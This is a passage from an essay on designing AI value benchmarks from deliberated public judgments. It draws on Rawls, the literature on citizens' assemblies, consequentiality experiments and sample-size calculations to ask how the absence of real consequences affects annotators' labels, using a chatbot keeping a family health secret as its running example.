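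Rawls let affected people inform the judgment without making it, as witnesses do in court. A benchmark team could do the same by having annotators hear from people who have kept or revealed a secret like the one in the scenario. Letting affected people make the decision as well is risky, because groups of stakeholders with high influence did not improve their reasoning in the two forums where researchers measured it.

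A lack of motivation is harder to fix with better information. Goldberg (2021), in *Just Advisory and Maximally Representative*, reports the political theorist Hubertus Buchstein's worry that members of a forum may lose their motivation if they realise nothing will follow from their work. Rawls's test wouldn't detect this. He asks that people want to reach the correct decision, but adds that it is enough if they don't want to avoid it, and a bored annotator meets that standard. Motivation can come from sources other than real consequences, though. The judges and lawyers who expected to explain their verdict face to face took more care over a case they knew was invented.

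How much this matters depends on what a team wants the answers for. Suppose 100 people discuss the item about the brother, and 70 conclude that the chatbot should keep the secret. Researchers could use this result as evidence of what people judge to be right on reflection, as a forecast of what people would do or accept, or as a decision the public has authorised.

### As evidence of what people judge to be right

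For this use, it helps that people have no personal stake. Having no effect on a real decision is a flaw only if it makes them careless or encourages them to say what sounds good. If the 70 people listened to one another, remembered the facts and said what they believed, their judgment is no less valuable even though no real brother depended on it.

*Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* proposes taking considered judgments about particular cases from the public instead of experts, arguing that philosophers' judgments are more likely to reflect principles they already hold. Rawls had the same concern in 1951. He excluded judgments that people reach by deliberately applying a principle, because using them to test that principle would be circular. If a group first agrees that chatbots must always respect confidences and then applies this rule to the case of the brother, its judgment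 reflects the rule and provides little independent evidence about the case.

The 30 people who disagreed are a bigger problem. Rawls also requires competent judges to give broadly the same answer at different times and places, since he saw no reason to trust a judgment they disagree on. If we apply this strictly, the item about the brother has no considered judgment and must be removed from the value reference, along with most of the questions where a reference would be most useful.

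The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes an objection to a related filter, Rawls's exclusion of judgments in which people have little confidence. Someone with far-right views may feel only a weak and confused attraction to equality. If we discard that judgment at the start because she is unsure of it, she may never find the principles that would have supported it. A group that discards a minority view could likewise miss the principles that would have supported it. Reporting a 70–30 split instead of the single label "keep the secret" preserves that view.

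### As a forecast of what people would do or accept

The lack of consequences is a flaw when judgments are used to forecast what people will do. A company may want to know how many users would stay with a chatbot that kept such a secret from them. An annotator can sincerely approve of secrecy and still cancel her subscription after a chatbot hides her own brother's illness from her. Judging what is right differs from choosing what to do, and people can be wrong even about their own future choices, as the mouse experiment suggests.

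Rawls's conditions would make the reference worse for forecasting whether people will keep using the chatbot. They exclude judgments made by people who are frightened or stand to gain or lose, but real users are sometimes frightened and often have something at stake, so a forecast has to include these influences. The forecast also has a right answer, which researchers can eventually check by seeing whether people stay.

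### As a decision on the public's behalf

A developer might go further and say that the public has decided in favour of secrecy. Adding consequences to the exercise wouldn't make this claim true. If the company promised to adopt whatever the 100 people concluded, those people would be deciding for millions of users who had never asked them to.

Political theorists have had this argument about citizens' assemblies. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, opposes letting minipublics make binding decisions. In her view, democracy requires citizens to be able to endorse the laws they live under as their own, so even when a law is good, someone has to convince the people who must obey it. Supporters say that minipublics' members resemble the population and that deliberation improves their opinions, but Lafont argues that neither point justifies giving them power.

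If the goal is a good decision, there is no reason to insist on a cross-section of the public. A panel of psychiatrists and privacy lawyers might do better with the case of the brother, and courts exclude biased jurors instead of trying to mirror the population. The same argument would count against elections, in which people vote without having deliberated.

If the members matter because they are like everyone else, disagreement among them is a problem. The 30 people who opposed secrecy heard the same evidence as the 70 who supported it, so an outsider can't assume that she would have joined the majority. She could study the reasons to find out, but then she would be trusting her own judgment instead of the group's. And the more the discussion changes the members' minds, the less their conclusion resembles what the public thinks.

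One reply is that people can have good reasons to let others decide. A patient who follows her doctor's advice hasn't given up her own judgment if she has reason to think the doctor is competent and honest. Likewise, a citizen can look at how organisers chose an assembly's members and whom the members heard, and conclude that the members are more likely than she is to get the answer right. Goldberg notes that some theorists defend such shortcuts because most people lack the resources to follow complicated political debates. Elected parliaments also pass many laws that most citizens have never studied, so ordinary government would also fail a strict requirement for everyone's endorsement.

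This reply works for people who have examined an assembly and trust it, but less well for those who have examined it and don't. They can vote against a member of parliament at the next election, but an assembly chosen by lot disbands without facing one. Lafont's *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* distinguishes political blind deference from the reflective and informational kinds, and better information about an assembly gives a dissenter no political control over it.

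Goldberg had 167 students in Stuttgart assess descriptions of forums with different features. They preferred forums that were highly representative but had little authority. However, the students had read arguments for and against various designs, including Lafont's critique, which may have influenced them.

Lafont does think minipublics can provide evidence. If most members of a representative group adopt a minority's view after hearing both sides, the minority can use this to challenge the majority, though nobody has to treat the result as final. Suppose most people want chatbots to tell the family, but deliberating groups keep moving towards secrecy. Privacy campaigners could then reasonably ask a regulator to reconsider the question.

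### Losing a decision in Ireland

Lafont's argument concerns what makes a decision legitimate. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) studied 1,309 Irish adults to address a separate question, whether people *see* a decision as legitimate. They chose Ireland because citizens' assemblies there have dealt with prominent issues such as abortion, and about two thirds of voters had heard of the main assembly.

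Participants read about a proposal to pay every adult €200 a week, replace most other welfare benefits and raise taxes, and said whether they supported it. They all then read an invented account in which the country had decided against their preference. A third read that no assembly had been involved, a third that an assembly had recommended what they wanted and been overruled, and a third that an assembly had recommended the opposite and been followed. Parliament made the final decision in half of the accounts, and voters made it by referendum in the other half.

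When parliament decided without an assembly, participants rated the fairness of the process at about 4.8 out of 10 and their willingness to accept the result at 5.6. The table shows how much each feature changed these ratings.

| Feature of the process | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| An assembly that got its way | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| An assembly that others overruled | +0.45 | +0.14 (not significant) |
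| A referendum instead of a vote in parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

Much of the benefit of an assembly therefore depended on someone following its recommendation. People were no more dissatisfied when the recommendation was ignored than when there was no assembly, and whether politicians or voters had overruled it made no significant difference. A referendum had a greater benefit than either kind of assembly. The gains from assemblies were mainly among people with little trust in politicians.

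The design leaves some doubt about why people accepted the result more readily when the authorities followed the assembly's recommendation. Every participant got a decision they opposed, so an assembly whose recommendation was followed had always disagreed with the participant. People may have been more accepting because the authorities respected the process, or because a well-informed group of citizens had made them doubt their own opinion. The decision was also fictional, so nobody's taxes or benefits changed.

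### Why a label has no mandate

A benchmark label has less standing than a recommendation that a government rejects. If the 100 people who discussed the brother had a whole weekend, excellent witnesses and a skilled moderator, their verdict would be better evidence of what people judge to be right. But no public authority asked for it or owes them a reply, and most chatbot users will never hear of it and have no way to appeal. A panel of doctors could be correct about the medication and still have no right to set the rule, and the same is true of a panel of thoughtful citizens.

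A developer that trains its chatbot to match a benchmark's labels is responsible for that decision. A high score on a deliberated benchmark can show that a model's answers resemble those people reach after discussion, but not that the public has consented to the model's behaviour.

An assembly that advises a regulator is in a different position, even if it splits 70–30 on the same question. When the regulator adopts the rule, opponents can challenge it in court or vote for a government that will repeal it. The rule gets its authority from that procedure and would have the same legal force if the regulator had consulted nobody. The assembly makes the rule better informed and, if the Irish results carry over, somewhat easier for the losing side to accept.

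## How can a benchmark with thousands of items make up for missing consequences?

A developer could give people's judgments on benchmark items real consequences by promising in advance to act on some of them. It couldn't act on all of them, because a large benchmark has thousands of items and many describe situations that no developer controls. The more items there are, the less likely any one answer is to change anything.

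### How scale dilutes influence

Suppose nine people judge each of 5,000 items, and the majority answer becomes the item's label. A company that runs a household chatbot promises to draw 20 items at random and adopt their labels as rules. Each label then has a 0.4% chance of becoming a rule.

One member of a group of nine decides the label only if the other eight split four against four. If each of the eight is equally likely to say yes or no, this happens in 70 of 256 equally likely combinations, or about 27% of the time. The chance that her answer changes a rule is therefore

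0.004 × 0.27 ≈ 0.0011,

or about 0.11%. In the model of influence and satisfaction, she would have to value the better outcome about 900 times as much as the satisfaction of giving the answer that sounds good. On an item where each of the others has an 80% chance of voting yes, her chance drops to about 0.02%.

Making the groups smaller hardly helps. With three people per item, the chance rises only to 0.2%. It would rise to 2.7% if the company acted on 500 items instead of 20, but the company would then have to commit to 500 rules before seeing them.

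Participants might think about the whole session instead of one item. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 424 paid fact-checkers completed an average of 18 items in about 53 minutes. Someone who judged 18 items under the company's promise would have a 7% chance that at least one took effect, and a 2% chance that her answer decided the outcome of one that did. That may be enough to make her take the session seriously, but her answer to the item about the brother would still have only a 0.11% chance of changing anything.

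Scale also limits how much people can discuss. The fact-checkers earned £15 an hour, so 45,000 judgments at their pace would cost about £33,000. Fifteen minutes of discussion per item would raise the total to about £169,000, before paying any moderators. So far, teams have chosen either many items or real deliberation. For *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark about when to depart from a rule to reach a goal, seven crowdworkers separately judged each of 1,200 scenarios. Hewitt and colleagues got 65 proposals from four weekend-style deliberations.

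### Labelling sessions and failed assemblies

Like the minipublics that failed to improve reasoning, many labelling sessions are short, end in a vote, include no group building and have little influence. They can be worse, because they allow less time for each issue. A "short" forum lasted less than three days but spent that time on one issue, while the fact-checkers spent three minutes on each item.

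In other ways the comparison is too pessimistic. None of the 22 minipublics was a labelling session, and although the vote in Valsamoggia hardened people's positions, strangers who have just read a scenario about an invented brother may have no position to defend.

Group building was associated with better reasoning in other forums with little influence, and it is cheap to copy. If nine people spend their first hour agreeing on how to talk to each other and then judge 20 items together, that hour adds 75p to the cost of each judgment. The team can also replace the show of hands with confidential ratings. Time to think is harder to provide, because a group can reuse its rules for discussion but has to think about each item afresh.

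### Acting on items drawn at random

Giving every answer a small chance of taking effect is called *random implementation*. The vote on baseball tickets suggested that a 20% chance is enough, but it didn't test any chance between zero and 20%.

In *Just Cheap Talk?*, Hufe and Weishaar (2025) tested a much smaller chance that a decision would count. They showed 1,602 American adults pairs of people, described by their earnings, working hours, education and a few other facts, and asked them to divide each pair's total earnings fairly. One group knew the task was hypothetical. The other knew that one of the people was real, and that the decision of one randomly chosen respondent would set this person's pay. The researchers had hired this person on a one-month contract that could pay from $500 to $5,700.

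The two groups gave almost identical answers. This result is unusually relevant to a value reference because, unlike in the payment experiments, respondents were deciding what would happen to someone else and had no money of their own at stake. When they answered some of the questions again a week later, their new answers had a correlation of 0.56 with their original ones. The correlation was slightly higher in the group with a real person, so the real consequence may have made answers a little less noisy.

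If half of the respondents were in that group, each had roughly a 1 in 800 chance (0.12%) of being chosen, almost the same as the annotator's 0.11%. Perhaps real consequences don't change fairness judgments when people have nothing to gain, or perhaps nobody takes a 1 in 800 chance seriously. Either way, a team shouldn't expect much from a draw with odds this long.

In *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) found some support for the idea that people discount small chances. Participants on a British online panel divided money between themselves and a stranger. Some knew that everyone would receive the money, some that one participant in ten would, and some that the payment was hypothetical. With £1 to divide, the three groups behaved alike. With £5, people who were certain to be paid became more selfish, while those with a one in ten chance behaved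 like the hypothetical group. The £5 experiment had only 308 participants, and they were dividing their own money, so the result may not carry over to annotators.

Researchers can give a choice a much better chance of being carried out when the outcome costs little. In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 65,000 people in 60 countries how to divide earnings between two workers. According to the study's registered plan, *Fairness Across the World* (2019), participants learned that their choice would have consequences in a real situation, unlike their answers to ordinary survey questions. The workers had done a job on an online marketplace and were waiting for a third party to settle their pay. Real consequences were possible at this scale only because bonuses for online work are small and researchers can pay them without asking anyone's permission.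 They can't change a chatbot's privacy rules in the same way.

The way a question is presented can change people's answers even when those answers have real consequences. In Telle and Tjøtta's *Context and preferences for equality in the spectator game*, participants divided money between other people. When the option of not redistributing was made more prominent, the share who chose it rose from 12.3% to 38.0%, although the available choices were the same. A team with a limited budget might learn more by testing the wording of its items than by paying for real consequences.

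Random implementation also requires a company that will keep its promise. The company would probably want a veto over harmful results, which would make the promise less believable. Many items also can't be implemented. For example, a company can adopt a rule about family secrets, but it can't make a general spare a kindergarten. Participants will notice which items can't take effect, so the team should draw only from items that someone can carry out, and say which ones they are.

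If the team draws the 20 items after everyone has answered, an annotator has the same tiny chance of deciding a rule on each of the 5,000 items. If it draws and announces them beforehand, that chance rises to 27% on those 20 and falls to zero on the rest. Announcing them gives up any effect on the other 4,980 items, but it allows a fair comparison between the two groups because the 20 were chosen at random.

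### Telling the truth about how answers will be used

The easiest remedy is a notice that tells respondents accurately what their answers will affect. If a company has promised to act on some of the answers, the notice could read: "A company will adopt the majority answer to 20 of these 5,000 questions as a rule for its chatbot. We will draw the 20 at random after everyone has answered." Without such a promise, it could read: "We will use your answers to score AI models. We know of no plan to change any product because of them."

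A notice works only if people understand it, and they often don't. Brañas-Garza and colleagues tried three wordings on another 299 people. Only about 30% understood that they would receive no money when the instructions called the payment "hypothetical", and about 10% did when the instructions asked them to imagine the situation. Only a plain statement that nobody would earn real money cleared up the confusion. People's beliefs about whether they would be paid were also a better predictor of how much they gave than the instructions were. Some annotators who see the word "hypothetical" may therefore think their answers count, much as many people who agreed to train an AI never read how their choices would be used.

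What a notice emphasizes can push answers in one direction. *Measuring consequentiality* (Mohr, Groothuis and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of survey scripts by Kabaya. Telling people that the results were relevant to policy raised support for the policy, while stressing that they would have to pay lowered it. A notice about the chatbot that mentions only leaked secrets, or only undetected emergencies, could have a similar effect. The safest notice describes what will happen to the answers and leaves out their possible consequences.

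The main weakness of telling annotators honestly how their answers will be used is that the truth is often discouraging. If nobody plans to act on the answers, an accurate notice can't make annotators feel influential, but it can still ensure that they all answer under the same conditions.

### Why not pretend?

A team could avoid the problem by falsely telling annotators that a company will adopt their answers. Kerr and colleagues convinced their mock juries of something similar, but they needed elaborate staging and had few participants. A benchmark needs thousands of sessions, often with people who regularly take part in research and talk to one another. The team will also want to publish its methods, which would expose the lie to the next group of annotators.

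Once people learn that such promises can be false, they have less reason to believe true ones, and every other remedy here depends on their believing what they are told. There is also an ethical objection. Someone who thinks she is setting a rule for millions of people may agonise over the answer or reveal painful experiences to persuade the group. A laboratory can explain the deception to her in person afterwards, but an online platform may lose contact with her when she closes the window. Lying to the people it consults also undermines a developer's attempt to show respect for the public's values.

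### Measuring what participants believe

People may not believe a notice that their answers have influence, so researchers ask how much influence they think they had. Mohr and colleagues surveyed 737 people in the Appalachian region about a tax to reduce polluted stormwater, and asked separately about beliefs that a single question would mix together. Participants rated their agreement with statements that policymakers would see the results, that the results could affect decisions, and that they had confidence in their county government. They also said whether they expected their taxes to rise and how concerned they were about the streams.

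Researchers have to decide who counts as believing that a survey has consequences. The *knife-edge* approach puts everyone who sees any chance of influence in one group and everyone else in another, in line with the theory that only a zero chance differs from the rest. A continuous measure uses degrees of belief instead. Mohr and colleagues tried several cut-offs and found each time that willingness to pay didn't differ significantly from zero among people who saw the survey as having no consequences. The estimates for everyone else were positive and changed little with the cut-off.

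This is encouraging for a benchmark team with room for only one or two questions, but it doesn't prove that people answer differently because they believe a survey will affect policy. People who believed this were more likely to support the policy. They may have supported it because they felt influential, or they may have expected the county to listen because they liked the idea.

For the household chatbot, a team could ask annotators how far they agree with these statements:

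- The company will see our group's answer.
- Our answer could change how the chatbot behaves.
- The company would carry out the change properly.
- The change would affect me or someone close to me.

Only the first two measure perceived consequentiality. The third measures the doubts about delivery that can make people vote against a principle they accept, and the fourth measures personal stake. Asking before the discussion could introduce the idea of influence, while asking afterwards lets people's answers affect their beliefs. A team could ask a random half of participants before and the other half afterwards, then compare the two groups.

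Mohr and colleagues also mention evidence that people who thought a survey had no consequences were less sensitive to the size of the benefit offered. A benchmark can check for this without asking annotators what they believe. The woman might lose some sleep without her medication in one version of the story and might die in another. If annotators give the same answers to both, they may not be paying attention to what would happen.

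### Choosing a principle that sets everyone's pay

Another way to reduce dilution is to attach the consequences to a general principle instead of single items. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) did this with income distribution in *Choosing Justice*. They wanted to know what people would choose if they didn't know whether they would end up rich or poor, the situation Rawls imagined in *A Theory of Justice*.

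Students in groups of five read about four principles: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average income, maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum income, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between rich and poor. They had to pass a test on the principles. In the main version of the experiment, they also made four practice choices for small sums to experience how each principle affected their pay. Each group then discussed which principle to adopt, for about 25 minutes on average.

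If all five agreed on a principle in a secret ballot, the researchers selected an income distribution that fitted it and randomly gave each student a place in that distribution. If they couldn't agree, the researchers drew a distribution that might fit no principle. The students therefore had a personal stake, but didn't know which principle would favour them. Because decisions had to be unanimous, each student could block any of them.

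Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, about three in four chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. Ten chose the highest average without a guarantee. Only one chose to make the lowest income as high as possible, the principle Rawls had expected. The choices were similar in Canada, Poland and two American universities. Every group that needed unanimity and could talk for as long as it liked reached agreement. Seven Polish groups failed to agree, but the organisers had made them vote after five minutes and didn't let them resume.

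The stakes were modest. In the practice choices, an income of $30,000 meant a payment of $3. Frohlich and Oppenheimer varied the size of the gains and, in some groups, gave everyone a $40 credit from which they could lose money. But none of their conditions was purely hypothetical, so we don't know whether groups would have chosen differently, or talked less carefully, with nothing at stake.

A benchmark needs far fewer principles than items. Suppose 50 principles cover the 5,000 items, and the company promises to adopt what groups of nine decide about 20 of them. An annotator's chance of changing a rule is then 0.4 × 0.27, or about 11%, which is 100 times as high as before. Paying one group of nine to discuss each principle for 15 minutes would cost about £1,700 in total, so the team could afford several groups per principle.

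The difficulty is in applying the principles to individual items. A group may agree that chatbots should keep health secrets unless someone is in serious danger, and then disagree about whether missed medication counts as serious danger. Jury researchers found that people can reject a general belief and still use it in a particular case. If the team just deduces the labels from the principles, the benchmark no longer contains any independent judgments about cases. The team would do better to have other groups judge a sample of the items directly, and to report how often the two methods agree.

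Income is also a convenient subject because researchers can pay participants according to the rule they choose. A rule about confidences has no equivalent payment. The nearest thing might be for participants to spend a month using a chatbot that follows their group's rule. They would experience living with the rule, but this would take much longer than a labelling session.

### Items that match real decisions

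A team can also include items that closely resemble decisions people have already made, and use the difference between the benchmark answers and the real decisions to judge the other items. The best example comes from Switzerland, where many municipalities held referendums between 1970 and 2003 on which immigrants should become citizens, according to MIT News. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant and accepted or rejected each one by secret ballot.

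*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) recreated these votes as a survey. In 2014, the researchers recruited 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities and showed them invented applicants with the same kinds of details, such as age, education, country of origin and command of German. They then compared how much each detail affected rejections in the survey and in the referendums. In the real votes, for instance, applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands.

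Respondents saw the applicants in one of five formats. University students and staff later took the survey in one of these formats. The table gives the correlation between applicants' chances of rejection as predicted from the survey and as predicted from the real votes.

| Format | Average error in the effects (points) | Largest error (points) | Correlation with predictions from real votes | Accepted every applicant |
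|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants side by side in a table | 2 | 9 | 0.75 | 56% |
| Two applicants, each described in a paragraph | 3 | 15 | 0.49 | 63% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 0.49 | 70% |
| One applicant described in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 0.44 | 72% |
| Two applicants in a table, choose one | 4 | 21 | 0.58 | – |
| Same, university students and staff | 7 | 28 | 0.23 | – |

The trolley experiments couldn't show whether a varied set of cases keeps the same order when the decisions become real. In the best format of the Swiss survey, the order largely matched the referendum results, even though nothing depended on the answers and more than ten years had passed since the votes. But the answers implied that about 21% of the actual applicants would be rejected, whereas voters had rejected 37%. A team could have used the survey fairly well to judge which applicants were more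 acceptable, but would have thought voters much more generous than they were if it had relied on the percentages.

The format that most resembled the real leaflets, a single applicant described in a paragraph, was among the worst. It almost completely missed the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants. Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that people weren't paying much attention, since 72% accepted everyone. People who saw two applicants at once spent about 60% more time on the task but didn't find it any longer or harder. So changing the layout may restore some of the care people lose when their answers have no consequences. A benchmark could show the story about the brother next to one in which the woman has told the chatbot about an affair, and ask about both.

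The university sample saw the same format as one of the main groups, but two thirds of its effects differed significantly from those in the real votes. The choice of judges therefore matters too, because adjusting for missing consequences would not correct for asking the wrong people.

The leaflets contained nearly everything that voters knew about most applicants, so the researchers could put the same facts in the survey. Few decisions are documented so well, and Yamamoto told MIT News that real decisions usually have components that surveys lack. Companies know how users react when a chatbot reveals something, but they rarely publish it. Those reactions also depend on much more than four sentences can describe.

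Even a perfect match between hypothetical answers and real votes would be the wrong target for some purposes. The Swiss constitution prohibits discrimination by origin, but origin was the strongest influence on the real votes. If survey respondents are kinder to Turkish applicants than voters were, the survey is a worse forecast of a referendum but may be better evidence of what people think is right. Matched items can show how far hypothetical answers are from real ones, but not which of the two a model should copy.

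### A study that assigns consequences at random

A benchmark team would need an experiment to find out how much consequences change the answers to its own items. Suppose a company agrees to adopt a rule about family members and health secrets. Groups of nine discuss the item about the brother with the same briefing, moderator and time limit. The team randomly assigns each group to be told either that the company will follow the majority of groups told the same thing, or that researchers will use the group's answer only to score models. Both statements have to be true, so the company must ignore the answers from groups told the second.

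The number of people needed depends on the size of the change the team wants to detect. Suppose support for telling the brother is 50% without consequences and 55% with them. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference with the usual 5% significance test, the number of people in each condition is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

This assumes that everyone answers independently, but people who have just talked to each other don't. If the correlation between the answers of two members of the same group is 0.1, the team has to multiply the number of people by 1 + (9 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.8, which brings it to about 2,810 per condition, or 313 groups of nine. At £15 per person for an hour-long session, participant payments alone would come to about £85,000 for both conditions.

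The same groups could test four items in an hour. Each estimate would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so a result close to zero would rule out a large shift but not a small one. Testing whether the order of items changes is harder, because the study would reliably detect a difference between two items' shifts only if it was about seven points or more.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends collecting background information before assigning people to conditions, tracking dropouts in each condition and fixing the rules for stopping early in advance. These precautions are especially useful here because the promise of influence can change who turns up. If everyone receives the same invitation and learns about the consequences only on arrival, the study measures how consequences affect the people who attend. Measuring how they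 affect attendance would need a separate experiment that varies the invitation. If participants also gave a confidential rating before the groups learned their condition, the team could measure how much each person's rating changed and might need fewer participants.

Comparing sessions run at different times is a weaker substitute. *ChatBench* (2025), which tests how well people solve problems with a chatbot's help, reports one pilot without rewards for correct answers and another with them. With rewards, accuracy on mathematics was higher in 19 of 27 comparisons, and conversations were slightly longer. This suggests a small benefit from incentives, but the pilots may have differed in other ways, and the result may not extend to deliberation because mathematics questions have right answers.

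### What a five-point shift would do

Suppose the study finds that consequences raise support by five points on every item. The table shows four items and a model that exactly matches the hypothetical percentages.

| Support without consequences | Support with consequences | Majority label | Model's error on the percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | Stays "no" | 5 points |
| 47% | 52% | Changes from "no" to "yes" | 5 points |
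| 53% | 58% | Stays "yes" | 5 points |
| 80% | 85% | Stays "yes" | 5 points |

A five-point upward shift in support changes the majority label only for items that had 45% to 50% support, and a downward shift only for those that had 50% to 55%. If support across 5,000 items is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, either shift changes about 250 labels. If the benchmark contains only contested items, with support spread evenly from 40% to 60%, a quarter of the labels change.

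If real answers are five percentage points higher than hypothetical answers on every item, scores based on percentages change on every item. This can reverse a comparison between two models, because a model that is five points too high on every hypothetical item matches the real answers perfectly.

These figures describe the majority in the whole population, and nine people are a noisy sample of it. If 55% of people would say yes to an item, a random group of nine will have a "no" majority 38% of the time, even before any discussion. For a contested item, asking more people may improve the label more than giving the original nine a decision with real consequences.

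### Reporting the conditions

Existing reporting standards cover part of what readers need. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to explain where items come from, what counts as a correct answer and why the answer key is valid. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), written for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, asks evaluators to report any important differences between the human and model versions of a test. *GAIN*, for instance, reports that its crowdworkers read the same instructions as the models but chose their answers with buttons.

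For a value reference, one difference is that people have beliefs about what their answers will do. A report on the item about the brother could describe the conditions like this:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| What participants heard about the use of their answers, word for word | "A company will adopt the majority answer to 20 of these 5,000 questions" |
| What the company had committed to | Adopt 20 labels within six months, with a veto for legal reasons |
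| Chance that this item would take effect | 0.4% |
| What participants believed | 35% thought their answer could change the chatbot |
| Who took part, and what the invitation promised | Online panel; the invitation didn't mention influence |
| Personal stake | 12% used the company's chatbot |
| People per item and time for discussion | Nine people, 15 minutes |
| How they gave final answers | Confidentially, after discussion |
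| Result | Six to three for keeping the secret |
| Evidence on real consequences | Randomised study of four similar items |

The numbers are invented, but a team could collect nearly all of them with a few extra questions. The full split is particularly important, because a reader who sees only "keep the secret" can't tell whether a small shift would have reversed the label. Once the company has had time to act, the team should also add a list of the rules the company adopted and those it vetoed, so that future annotators can judge whether to believe the next promise.
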